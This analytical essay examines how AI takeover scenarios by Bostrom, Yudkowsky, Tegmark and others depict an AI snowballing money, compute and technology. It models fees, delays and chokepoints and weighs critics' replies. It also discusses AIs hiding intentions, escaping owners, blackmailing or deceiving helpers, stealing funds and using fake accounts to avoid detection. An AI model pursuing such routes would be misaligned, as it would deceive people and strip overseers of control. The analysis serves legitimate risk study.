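# Easy resource growth in AI takeover scenarios: what the stories leave out and whether it matters

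## What takeover scenarios are, and what it means for resources to snowball

A takeover scenario is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could take control of the world against human wishes. Most of the well-known ones come from people who think the danger is real and want others to take it seriously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included one in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the physicist Max Tegmark opened *Life 3.0* (2017) with the story of an AI's rise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the subject since the early 2000s, wrote another with Nate Soares for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and a group of other forecasters published in April 2025, describes events almost month by month.

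Midway through many of these stories, the AI system goes from having very little to having a great deal. It gets some money and buys computers, which make it more capable, so it gets money faster. Resources snowball when each gain in money, computing power or ability is used to get the next, larger gain. Critics object that the stories make this growth too smooth, with few fees, queues or unhelpful suppliers. Defenders answer that a system clever enough to be dangerous would cope with such obstacles, so leaving them out does no harm.

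How much an omission matters depends partly on what the author was trying to do. A forecaster who leaves out a six-month wait makes a different sort of mistake from someone who only wants to illustrate a possibility, though how much either story can prove about the real risk is a separate question. Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun that most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, whereas *AI 2027* was an attempt to predict. In the summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the team lists trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI among its inputs. Kokotajlo also told the Lawfare podcast that the team considered the scenario the most likely of many possible futures, but that the real one would probably differ from it in many ways. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* said the text could be read as a forecast or as speculative fiction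 meant to persuade the reader, and recommended both readings. Yudkowsky (2013) cautioned in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that any detailed story brings in many auxiliary assumptions.

Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* contrasts Yudkowsky's kind of scenario, in which one superintelligent system quickly takes over, with futures in which people hand large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants of roughly human ability. These assistants don't have to raise their own starting money, because their owners have already given them budgets and machines.

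### Good's explosion and the wider loop

The oldest version of the snowball involves intelligence rather than money. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good expected that first machine to be very expensive, but his account of machines designing better machines includes no costs.

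Whether that loop takes off depends on the returns to reinvested thinking. Yudkowsky borrows the multiplication factor *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In the pessimistic case for AI, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle", work *w* spent on self-improvement yields a gain of only log(*w*). Reinvesting that gain yields log(*w* + log(*w*)), which is hardly more. If *w* is 1,000, the gain rises from 6.908 to 6.915. In the optimistic case, a system quickly gets back much more than it puts in.

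The evidence doesn't settle whether AI progress would explode or fizzle out. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) say that progress accelerates if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the quality of the resulting software. They cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of cognitive input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that includes values on both sides of the threshold of 1. They give the software loop about an even chance of accelerating by itself. Even if it does, the acceleration may not last long. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a population of digital researchers that keeps doubling until it reaches some other limit, and reports Davidson's estimate that the likeliest result is about three years of AI progress in one.

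One such limit is compute, the processing power developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes mostly from specialised chips called GPUs. A trained model consists of its weights, a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy easily, but running the copy takes compute. As Joe Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), more compute would let a power-seeking system run more copies of itself, run them faster or train new systems, so it matters a good deal how easily the system could hack, buy, rent or manufacture the hardware. Chip plants cost billions of dollars, and manufacturing can take a long time.

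In the wider loop, an AI uses its abilities to earn money, spends the money on compute, and uses the compute to become more capable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models a similar loop, in which higher output finances more compute and data collection, and treats it as a possible way to relieve the bottlenecks that would stall Good's loop. The two loops can run together. Yudkowsky's explosive case has the AI rewriting its software or "buying (or stealing)" access to far more hardware. An AI can improve its own code on hardware it already has without anyone's consent, at least for a while, but to get more hardware it has to deal with customers, banks, cloud companies and chip makers, or else deceive or rob them.

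Resources can also snowball through robbery. In the model of *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), people are ranked by power, and an AI that reaches a given level of power can take everything held by those below it. Gaining power uses up resources, so the AI must first take enough from the weak to gain the power to rob the strong. To start this process, the model assumes the AI can rob the weakest person without using any resources. The process could still fail at any level where the next increase in power requires more resources than the AI has collected so far.

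In takeover scenarios, an AI system's resources usually snowball until it has what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. Because this advantage is relative, the system can become very rich without gaining a lead if every company and government is growing as fast as it is. This is one reason why a general economic boom, even one that doubles world output every few months, is not yet a takeover. A later threshold is self-sufficiency, the point at which AI systems could maintain and extend their hardware and power supply without human workers. A system might gain a decisive strategic advantage well before it becomes self-sufficient, and it would then still need people to keep its hardware and power supply running.

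### Loss, delay and chokepoint

Each turn of the wider loop consists of conversions, steps in which one kind of resource turns into another, such as money into compute. A conversion can go wrong in three ways, each of which does a different kind of damage.

Conversion loss is the share of a resource that disappears when it is converted into another. Suppose a system steals $100,000 in cryptocurrency and has to pass it through three middlemen, each of whom keeps a fifth of what he receives. The system is left with $51,200. Stealing ten times as much would leave it with ten times as much after the fees, so a large enough theft can make up for a single round of losses. In a loop, the loss recurs on every turn, so growth depends on whether each turn still brings in more than it uses up.

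Delay is the time a conversion takes no matter how much anyone spends on it. Davidson and colleagues give about three months for training a new leading AI model, many months for putting new chip technology into factories and printing a useful stock of chips, and years for building new factories. These waits make the turns less frequent but don't lose any money. Yudkowsky's nuclear example shows how much this can matter. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, as fission products broke down, and *k* would have been below 1 without them. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had produced the same *k* on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times faster with the same return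 per turn.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the corresponding point about AI using what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. However large the improvement each time around, capability can grow towards infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time. Davidson and colleagues expect that AI could shorten some of the delays in the loop as it improves the technology, but they consider a jump from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because compute is limited and training takes months.

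A chokepoint is a step controlled by a few suppliers or authorities who can cap or stop the flow of resources. Unlike a fee or a waiting time, it involves someone who can refuse. If a cloud company lets new customers rent no more than 50 GPUs, a customer with $10 million gets the same 50 as a customer with $100,000. Across the industry, Davidson and colleagues note that continued progress in chip technology would depend on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so the owners of those firms would have some indirect power over it.

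Friction is the word for all three together.

### An invented example

In this invented example, with prices chosen for easy arithmetic, an AI system starts with $1 million. At the start of each month, it spends all its money renting GPUs at $3 an hour, then does work on them that earns $4 per GPU-hour. Every dollar becomes about $1.33 in a month, so after *n* months the system has $1 million × (4/3)^*n*, which is about $31.6 million after twelve months.

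Three variants each add one friction. In the first, the system loses 40% of its earnings before it can spend them on renting more GPUs. In the second, it loses none, but each cycle takes three months instead of one. In the third, it can rent at most 500 GPUs, which at 730 hours a month gives it 365,000 GPU-hours and a profit of at most $365,000 a month.

| | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
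|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | $31.6 million | $997 million | $31.5 billion |
| Loss of 40% of earnings | $0.07 million | $0.005 million | $0.0003 million |
| Three-month cycle | $3.2 million | $10.0 million | $31.6 million |
| Cap of 500 GPUs | $5.3 million | $9.7 million | $14.1 million |

Losses can reverse growth. If the system loses 40% of its takings, it keeps only $2.40 of each $4 it earns. That is less than the $3 it spent, so its fortune shrinks by a fifth every month. The break-even point is a loss of 25%. With a loss of 10%, the system would still have $8.9 million after a year and be growing. Losing 40% of its profit, as with a tax, would have the same result, because that is only 10% of its takings.

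Delay slows growth but doesn't change its form. The system on three-month cycles also reaches $31.6 million, two years later. That delay may matter a great deal if someone is looking for the system during those two years.

A chokepoint makes growth linear, so it can look like the mildest friction over a short period and still be the worst over a long one. The cap has no effect in the first month, because $1 million pays for only about 457 GPUs. From the second month on, the system adds $365,000 a month, however much cash it has. After a year it is ahead of the delayed system, after two years the two are about level, and after three it has less than half as much.

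The frictionless row is also somewhat doubtful, because growth would create friction that was absent at the start. By the end of the third year, that system could rent more than 14 million GPUs at once. Long before then, its own demand would have pushed up the rent, and it would have had trouble finding customers still willing to pay $4 for the work.

However, the AI system in the example does nothing to get around the cap. Yudkowsky objects to this picture, observing that uranium bricks do not try to push the control rod back out, whereas a rational agent looks for a way past whatever obstructs it. Suppose a reseller offers GPUs beyond the first 500 at $3.60 an hour. The system then has about $9.0 million after a year instead of $5.3 million, and its growth compounds again. In effect, it has swapped a chokepoint for a loss. Whether such a swap is available, and at what price, depends on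 the chokepoint, since many people will resell computing time but very few can build an advanced chip plant.

Pointing out that the author left out the friction is therefore only the start of a criticism. Leaving out a 10% fee changes when the AI gets rich, but leaving out a 40% fee changes whether it gets rich at all. Which frictions belong in the story also depends on where the first resources come from. An AI that invents a new technology may need little money, but it has to get the technology built. One that earns its first money needs customers and somewhere to keep the proceeds. One that steals has to spend the money without being caught. One whose owners hand it everything may meet hardly any friction until it wants something they will not give. A critic therefore has to check, for each story, which losses, delays and chokepoints the author shows at work, which the author skips, and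 which the author argues would not hold the system back.

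## Stories in which invention replaces money and factories

The oldest kind of takeover scenario hardly involves the economy. A superintelligence works out how to build one very powerful technology and gets somebody to make the first small piece, which then builds the rest. The AI doesn't need to get rich, because it will soon have machines that make whatever it wants out of common materials. The technology is usually molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things, including copies of themselves, by placing individual molecules. Nobody has made such machines yet.

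### A plan that takes a week

Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) contains an early version of the story. He argues that a fast mind could be a great threat even if it had to wait for slow human hands. He imagines human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only with mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre a second. Everyone inside would work on getting faster arms. A mind that thought a million times faster than a human would get through a year of thinking every 31 seconds, and so would be in much the same position. It would look for "rapid infrastructure", his term for a means of acting on the world quickly and on a large scale.

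In the route Yudkowsky imagined, the AI first solves a hard scientific problem. It then emails orders for materials to commercial laboratories, some of which already advertised a 72-hour turnaround, and finds one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into doing some simple work with the parcels. The result is a very primitive machine that follows instructions and helps to build a better one, which in turn helps to build one better still. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week from when the AI became able to solve the problem.

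Only three conversions remain in this story. The AI uses money or pressure to get a helper's work, uses a design to order materials, and uses laboratory time to turn the materials into a working machine. It needs very little of each. The machines then copy themselves, so their number snowballs, and no bank or cloud company can interrupt the growth.

Yudkowsky left the money out on purpose. He thought that people who imagine an AI making a fortune on the stock market are picturing a human genius, which makes a good story because the heroes can still win. In his view, an AI with rapid infrastructure would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure.

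Waiting still matters in Yudkowsky's chapter, though. In one of his examples, an AI solves the scientific problem three days before a rival but gets nanotechnology only six hours before it, so it loses most of its lead between the idea and the machine. He was already wary of detailed stories, and he presented the plan only as one he had thought of himself. An AI with 19,500 years' worth of thinking time in that week might well think of a better one.

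By 2022 Yudkowsky had dropped most of this caution. He used the same plan in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human thinking, would kill everyone. He claimed that a sufficiently powerful system with a reasonable connection to the outside world would have little difficulty gaining overwhelming capabilities without relying on human infrastructure. In this version, the human helper does not know that the job comes from an AI. The final machines copy themselves using sunlight and air, so the AI becomes self-sufficient without a robot industry. Yudkowsky no longer said how long the plan would take, and he called it his "lower-bound model" of what a superintelligence could do.

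He also recalled that critics of the earlier version had doubted whether even a superintelligence could solve the scientific problem without planet-sized computers. He heard that objection less often after 2020, when an AI system far short of superintelligence made a large advance on the problem. That counts in his favour, but the advance was in a computational step, and the steps that require shipping and laboratory work are as slow as before.

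In the book he wrote with Soares three years later, the AI, called Sable, gets nanotechnology only late in the story.

### Bostrom's phases and superpowers

Chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a version that depends less on any particular invention. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, describes four phases a takeover could go through. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes more and more useful for improving itself. Second, the AI does most of the improving and sets off an intelligence explosion. Third, it prepares in secret, making a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and escaping from human control if it has to. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps killing the humans first so that nobody can oppose it.

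During the second phase the AI may acquire up to six "cognitive superpowers": strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and amplifying its own intelligence. It can use some of these to develop others, so an AI that is very good at AI research could give itself social skills. Hacking can bring in hardware and money, and economic productivity can earn more money to spend on the takeover. Bostrom's list therefore covers resources, but as abilities to acquire them. He outlines the four phases without giving a price or duration for any of them.

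Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with all six superpowers would therefore, by definition, be better than everyone else put together at getting whatever it lacked. But knowing that an AI is better at technology research than the rest of the world isn't enough to know how long its research would take, since the rest of the world also has to wait for experiments to finish.

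In his review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether greater intelligence brings power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small improvement in the brain gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis answered that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compared the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

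### Fifteen years for a fighter jet

In 2022 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to such takeover scenarios from Yudkowsky and two other writers on AI risk, Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky. The critic argued that more thinking alone doesn't speed up research. The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, and funding has grown too, yet it isn't clear that science or the economy advances much faster. Many fields lack data, which somebody has to collect with instruments that may not exist yet. Others lack a concept whose groundwork nobody has laid. Once the groundwork is there, several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that a lack of clever people hadn't delayed it.

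Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. The critic replied that its makers had spent far longer developing it. The critic also argued that a program can learn Go by playing itself because Go is a closed game in which both players can see everything, and that research can't be done this way.

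Building something new takes research, precise manufacturing, particular raw materials, repeated tests and know-how that people get only by doing the work. Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Getting a new chip from design to manufacture also takes years. The critic concluded that even an early AGI would need years to design and build a nanofactory, and that doing so in secret would be harder still. A few people hired online couldn't put one together in months, however clever the AI instructing them. Simulations wouldn't remove the need for experiments either, because both data and computing power would run short.

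The critic's last doubt was whether an AI could recruit helpers. Napoleon and other conquerors won followers largely through personal presence and achievements, and an AI that communicates by text or video would have trouble doing the same. If it used a human front man, it would come to depend on him. If it relied on money, governments could freeze its accounts. These problems are more serious for an AI that needs a large following than for Yudkowsky's, which needs one person for a short job.

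Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in the comments. He agreed that present-day humans would need many years to build a nanofactory, but he didn't think this was strong evidence about a superintelligence. He gave the example of speedrunners, who try to finish video games as fast as possible. Even without exploiting bugs, they are usually much faster than reasonably good players because they know what they are doing. He thought intelligence could substitute for experiment to some extent, so a sufficiently intelligent system might need orders of magnitude less experimentation. He also thought it would run better experiments, because it would start from a huge number of carefully chosen hypotheses. As for the helpers, he noted that many people in history have held power through a nominal ruler, and that an AI trained on the whole internet and on conversations with millions of people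 would have had plenty of opportunity to learn how to persuade people.

The speedrunning example is weaker than it looks. Speedrunners know what to do because they have played the game many times, and the critic's point was that nobody has ever carried out an AI takeover.

Kokotajlo made a better argument, based on the number of technologies. He said that of all the advanced technologies that could give an AI a huge advantage, only one has to be of the kind where intelligence can mostly replace experiment. Suppose there are ten candidates, each with a 10% chance of being that kind. If the chances are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one qualifies. But they may not be independent. If new machines in general need a lot of testing, all ten could fail to qualify for the same reason, and the chance might be little better than 10%.

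He expected it to take between a day and five years to get from roughly human-level AI to swarms of tiny robots, and guessed that the critic might say three to ten years. He pointed out that the two ranges overlap. But five years is about 1,800 times as long as a day, and only the short end of his range resembles Yudkowsky's story.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

*Contra EY*, a reply that appeared about a week after *AGI Ruin*, pointed to what it called an unstated assumption, that the AI could carry out its plan without much trial and error. Lockheed, which had decades of earlier aircraft to learn from, designed and built the P-80 jet in 143 days during the Second World War. The Wright brothers, by contrast, took four years to build their first successful aeroplane, and mass production came another 23 years later. LEDs took at least thirty years to go from experiment to commercial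 lighting. From such cases, *Contra EY* estimated that an AI would need at least thirty years before it could manage without human hands.

That figure probably overstates the delay. One commenter pointed out that the historical gaps include years when few people were working on the problem or the right materials didn't exist. An AI that worked on nothing else and started with everything people have learned since could skip much of that time.

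Another commenter thought the crux was how well an AI could simulate physical systems, since the relevant laws of physics are already known and a perfect simulation would make real experiments unnecessary. A commenter called anonymousaisafety replied that a simulation of a continuous process moves forward in small steps, and that smaller steps make the result more accurate but the program slower. The chip company Nvidia had used AI to cut one calculation from three hours to three seconds, with 94% accuracy. Engineers would welcome that speed while trying out ideas, but they would still want to run the slow version before sending a design to the factory, because manufacturing takes weeks or months.

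Others answered that the AI wouldn't have to simulate everything. It could choose designs that were easy to predict, build in generous safety margins and keep backup plans. Someone who simulates materials for a living added that exact calculations are impossibly slow but that approximations work quite well for many purposes. So an AI could probably skip many of the experiments that people would need. To skip nearly all of them, it would need an easily predictable design for a kind of machine nobody has built, and no one in the discussion offered one.

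How long the AI's plan takes depends heavily on how many rounds of experiments it needs. If each round of ordering, testing and redesigning takes a week, a plan that works first time takes a week, one that needs fifty rounds takes about a year, and one that needs five hundred takes more than nine years. Thinking a million times faster may reduce the number of rounds, but it doesn't make the parcels arrive sooner. The AI could run many tests at once, but it would then have to pay for more materials, helpers and laboratory space, so it would need the money that invention was supposed to replace.

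### What a lower bound can prove

Yudkowsky argues that a real superintelligence would come up with a better plan than his, so finding flaws in his plan doesn't make anyone safer. This is a fair reply to critics who think that refuting the plan refutes the danger, since another plan might work even if his wouldn't. If his plan would work in a week, a superintelligence would need a week at most. But critics doubt that it would work without years of testing, and if they are right, the plan doesn't show that a superintelligence could succeed that quickly.

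*AGI Ruin* gives a second lower bound. Yudkowsky says he uses nanotechnology as his example because people have analysed in some detail what nanomachines could do at a minimum, given known physics. Those analyses cover finished machines and don't estimate how many attempts would fail before one worked.

He does argue that smarter systems can learn from less evidence, which bears on delay. In principle, each bit of new information can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions could pick out one design from about a million. Humans learn much less efficiently than that. But however few questions the AI asks, it can start at once only if the answers are already in published research. Otherwise it has to wait for a laboratory to find them.

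Yudkowsky also observes that it would be too expensive to train an AI on a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, so any AI that could build it would have to apply skills learned elsewhere to a problem it had never practised. This doesn't show that the first dangerous AI would be able to do that. His pessimism about controlling AI rests largely on how hard people find it to get something new right on the first try. He may be right that a superintelligence would find it much easier, but on the question of delay, calling the plan a lower bound mostly restates the assumption that thought can replace experiment.

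### Which frictions the stories include

Yudkowsky's two versions treat the three kinds of friction very differently.

| | What he shows | What he skips | What he answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion loss | Nothing | Wasted materials, payments to unreliable helpers | The AI buys so little that losses hardly matter |
| Delay | Delivery and laboratory turnaround, about a week in the 2008 version | Failed attempts, testing and redesign | A smarter system needs less evidence |
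| Chokepoints | The need for at least one human helper | Suppliers who refuse an order, a helper who backs out or tells someone | If one path is blocked, the AI takes another |

Leaving out the losses matters little, because an AI that makes only a few small purchases can afford to waste half its money. His answer on chokepoints is reasonable for the helper, since many people are online and the AI needs only one. It is less convincing for any step that only a few laboratories could perform. The failed attempts are the most serious omission, because they could turn a week into several years. Bostrom's four phases, as outlined, include none of these frictions, and he relies on the AI's superpowers to overcome them all.

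## Stories in which the AI earns its first resources

Yudkowsky's AI buys a few parcels and needs hardly any money, but Max Tegmark's AI earns a fortune before it builds anything. Tegmark's story opens *Life 3.0* and also appears in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*. The AI, Prometheus, belongs to the Omegas, a secretive team inside a technology company that plans to take over the world for humanity's good. The Omegas run Prometheus on a private cluster with no internet connection and handle all its dealings with the outside world, so strictly speaking the takeover is theirs. The story is still a useful test of the wider loop because Tegmark gives prices and dates for many of the turns.

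### Doubling every eight hours

The Omegas have made Prometheus skilled at one task, programming AI systems, because they believe Good's argument about an intelligence explosion. When they start it at nine on a Friday morning, it is slightly worse at this than they are but vastly faster. By ten it has redesigned itself once. By two in the afternoon it has reached version 5.0 and far exceeded their targets, and that night they put version 10.0 to work.

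Prometheus's first job is on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where businesses paid people small sums for tasks such as transcribing recordings and classifying images. Prometheus can do about half the kinds of task acceptably, and it writes a small separate program for each. The Omegas run these programs on computers rented from Amazon's cloud business and earn more than $2 for every dollar of rent. Customers typically pay after about eight hours, and the Omegas spend the earnings on more rented computers, so their money doubles three times a day. Tegmark doesn't give the starting sum, but it needn't be large. A profit of $1 million a day is about $333,000 every eight hours, which requires an outlay of about the same amount if the money doubles each time. Four doublings earlier, the outlay would have been about $21,000.

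The growth stops at around $1 million a day, because the Omegas are running out of tasks and can't take more without attracting attention. They look for other sources of income, but new regulations have made the stock market less promising. Computer games look best, since the Omegas reckon they could produce one in a day with $1 million of computing and earn $250 million from it within a week. But a security specialist points out that a game needs full access to the player's computer, which might give Prometheus a way to escape. The same worry rules out most other software, and the Omegas avoid physical goods because manufacturing is slow.

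The remaining option is to make films. On Sunday morning Prometheus is still bad at this, but it can watch a two-hour film in about a minute. By Sunday night it has finished an animated film, using most of the day's $1 million. The Omegas open a streaming site the following Friday and charge 49 cents for most episodes. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three months.

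| Period | Daily income | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| First weekend | Up to $1 million | 8 hours |
| Next five weeks | $1 million to $10 million | About 10 days |
| Two months after that | $10 million to $100 million | About 18 days |

At its original growth rate, the business in Tegmark's story would have gone from $1 million to $100 million a day in 53 hours. By his own figures, growth ends up more than fifty times slower than it began, which partly answers critics who find it too smooth.

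He gives few financial figures after that. The Omegas hire engineers to build data centres, partly because renting so much cloud computing would attract suspicion. They pass Prometheus's research to teams of scientists, and within two years have better computer hardware than anyone else. Technology companies they secretly own take over one industry after another. They deliberately run their news channels at a loss to win viewers' trust, and about two years in the channels begin to promote a political programme. Parties that adopt it win elections in country after country, and an alliance of the Omegas' companies gradually takes over the work of governments.

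Political support costs the companies little in this story. The poorest half of humanity had only about 4% of world income, so the companies could improve those people's lives with a modest share of their profits. However, elections are held only every few years, no matter how much money a party has, and Tegmark doesn't say how long this last stage takes.

### How much money was there to earn?

Tegmark was right that there would be a limit to what the Omegas could earn on MTurk, but he probably set it too high. Panos Ipeirotis, a business professor at New York University, analysed the marketplace for four years and could only put its turnover between $10 million and $150 million a year, as Guarino reports in *How Many Full-Time Mechanical Turks Work for Amazon?* Even the upper figure is about $410,000 a day. If the tasks Prometheus could do made up half of that, the Omegas could have earned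 at most about $205,000 a day, or less than $14,000 at the lower figure.

Wage data lead to a similar estimate. Hara, Adams and colleagues recorded 3.8 million tasks and found median earnings of about $2 an hour (*Data-Driven Analysis of Workers’ Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*). Ipeirotis estimated that 2,000 to 5,000 workers were on the site at any moment (NYU Stern, *Professor Panos Ipeirotis' research on Mechanical Turk*). Five thousand workers at a time, each earning $2 an hour, would make $240,000 a day in total. This is only a rough check, because the average wage may well have been higher than the median.

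Buyers were scarce too. The Pew Research Center counted 294 that posted work over five days in December 2015, so the Omegas would have needed an average of $17,000 from each to earn $5 million in that time. The story takes place at an unstated later date, when the market might be bigger. The Pew Research Center (2016) cites a World Bank report that put the whole online outsourcing industry at roughly $2 billion in 2013 and predicted $15 billion to $25 billion by 2020. But $1 million a day from one website would have been about 18% of the entire industry in 2013.

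Staying unnoticed would also have been harder than Tegmark suggests. The Omegas work through thousands of accounts in the names of fictitious people. In the forum discussion that Guarino describes, workers agreed that nobody could make more than about $20,000 a year on MTurk. To earn $1 million a day without any account exceeding that yearly amount, the Omegas would need more than 18,000 accounts, several times the number of people normally working there.

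A lower ceiling on earnings would delay the Omegas but not stop them. Their first film cost nearly $1 million. Saving that much would have taken about five days at $205,000 a day, or more than ten weeks at the lower estimate, not counting the cloud bill. They could also have used other marketplaces, but they would have needed a new set of fake workers for each one.

### Who signs the contracts?

The Omegas create the MTurk accounts and shell companies in the months before the launch, so Prometheus never has to open a bank account. Afterwards they buy the advertising and recruit the staff themselves, because they don't trust Prometheus with those jobs. Lawyers hide who owns the technology companies, and proxies file the patents.

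An AI acting alone would have no legal standing to own a company or sign a contract. It would need a false identity or a person willing to act for it, and Tegmark never has to explain how it would get either. This may not be much of an obstacle for small sums, since plenty of people will lend their name for a fee. It becomes a bigger problem as the business grows, because a front man who legally owns a company taking in $100 million a day has an obvious reason to keep the money, and the AI can't take him to court.

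But the business Tegmark describes could probably run for some time without the Omegas. The data centre staff think they work for an ordinary cloud company whose sales team is somewhere else, and most of the media company's employees assume that other people are making the films. If Prometheus gained control of the messages from head office, many of them might carry on as before. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Tegmark retells the story later in the book and considers the possibility that Prometheus breaks free of its owners. It might inherit a working business if it escaped in the third year, but if it escaped on the first Friday it would have to earn money under a false name or steal it. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has some freelance income but gets its start by theft.

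The owners also slow Prometheus down. They stay out of the games market and refuse to build robotic factories it could control directly. An AI without owners could enter that market and build those factories, so it might grow faster than Prometheus once it found a way to hold money.

### Hanson's objection to the first day

The economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing critic of sudden-takeover stories, reviewed the book in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI rapidly redesigning its own software. Hanson retells the money-making without disputing it, but he doubts the account of the ten hours before it, when Prometheus goes from being slightly worse than its makers at programming AI to doing half the tasks on MTurk. It does this without vast amounts of hardware or large records of how people did those tasks.

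Hanson thinks this would require a simple, general method, not yet found, for making a machine better at abstract thinking. The machine could then learn any particular skill from modest amounts of data. People don't learn like that. Students mostly learn specific skills, and many struggle to apply a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. Hanson also objects that no other team comes close to the Omegas, although technology has mostly advanced gradually and the leading team has usually had only a modest lead. Tegmark argues that a team with a fast enough way to grow could stay ahead. Hanson agrees, but doesn't see this as a reason to expect that anyone will find one.

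Impett writes in *Prometheus Wired* that many AI researchers would question whether a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without being able to touch anything in it.

Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026) cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland in which as many as 46% of MTurk workers used AI models to complete tasks. This supports Tegmark on one point, since models that had learned mostly from text could evidently do much of this work. But a large share of the workforce had access to them, which is closer to Hanson's expectation than to one team with a secret.

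Hanson's point about rivals also applies to the Omegas' income, though he doesn't pursue it. Suppose a second team puts a similar AI to work on MTurk and the price of a task falls by half. The Omegas then earn about $1 instead of $2 for each dollar they spend on rented computing, and their money stops growing. Hanson's point about learning doesn't affect their income in this way, because even if he is wrong and Prometheus can learn everything in a day, the Omegas still need enough customers and accounts.

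### Buying skilled work

It is surprisingly hard to buy the very best work. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he started the rocket company Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later and had much less money for most of its history. Blue Origin now has about 11,000 staff and SpaceX about 13,000, yet SpaceX is far ahead. Similarly, the Wright brothers beat Samuel Langley's well-funded aeroplane project with the resources of a bicycle shop.

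Two examples don't establish a rule, but there are good reasons to expect the pattern. Someone without talent in a field has trouble recognising it in others. Very talented people are also rare, and many care more about a particular project than about pay. So a rich newcomer may spend a lot on salaries and still get mediocre work (a conversion loss), or be unable to hire the few people it needs (a chokepoint).

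AI that could do such work would remove most of this friction. A buyer would still have to find out which system was best, and AI systems are difficult to test. But once somebody had found a good one, anyone who could pay for the computing could run thousands of copies, and none of them would turn down the work for a more interesting project.

An AI that supplies its own labour doesn't have to look for workers. In Tegmark's story, Prometheus writes the scripts, animates the characters and designs the data centres, so the Omegas can get more skilled work by renting more computers. They still hire large numbers of world-class scientists and engineers to build the new hardware. Tegmark says that Prometheus has already worked out the next steps, so progress depends on how fast it can teach people to carry them out. The recruits therefore don't need to supply brilliant ideas, but Tegmark doesn't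 explain how the Omegas find all those scientists and persuade them to move.

If AI labour is for sale, however, anyone with money can buy it. A company with $20 billion could hire a million times as much as an AI with $20,000. Small, talented teams could once beat rich ones because talent was hard to buy. Without that advantage, a poor AI would find it harder to catch up. Prometheus avoids this problem only because the Omegas don't let anyone else use it.

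### Which frictions would stop the Omegas?

Tegmark mostly leaves out conversion losses, but they matter little at the start. Guarino puts Amazon's cut of MTurk payments at 10%. Even if that came out of the $2 the Omegas earn for each dollar they spend, they would keep $1.80 and double their money in about nine and a half hours instead of eight. Growth would stop only if they lost half their takings. Fees might hurt the film business more. A fixed card charge of 30 cents per payment would take most of the price of a 49-cent episode, though the Omegas could avoid that by selling whole series at once.

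He is more careful about delay. He includes the eight-hour wait for payment, the weekend it takes to learn film-making, the week before the site opens and the two years before the new hardware arrives. He doesn't say how long the data centres take to build, only that Prometheus designed them to go up as fast as possible.

Of the chokepoints in the story, he gives the least attention to Amazon, which rents the Omegas their computers and runs the marketplace where they earn their money. Amazon suspects nothing in the story, but the real company could cut workers off abruptly. 404 Media reported in *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work* that at least dozens of people had suddenly lost access to MTurk, some with money still in their accounts. The Omegas could absorb the loss of a few dozen accounts, but a wider check for false identities during the first weekend could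 cost them their income and whatever Amazon hadn't yet paid out. They would then have to ask their own company's chief financial officer for more money.

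## Stories in which the AI steals its first resources

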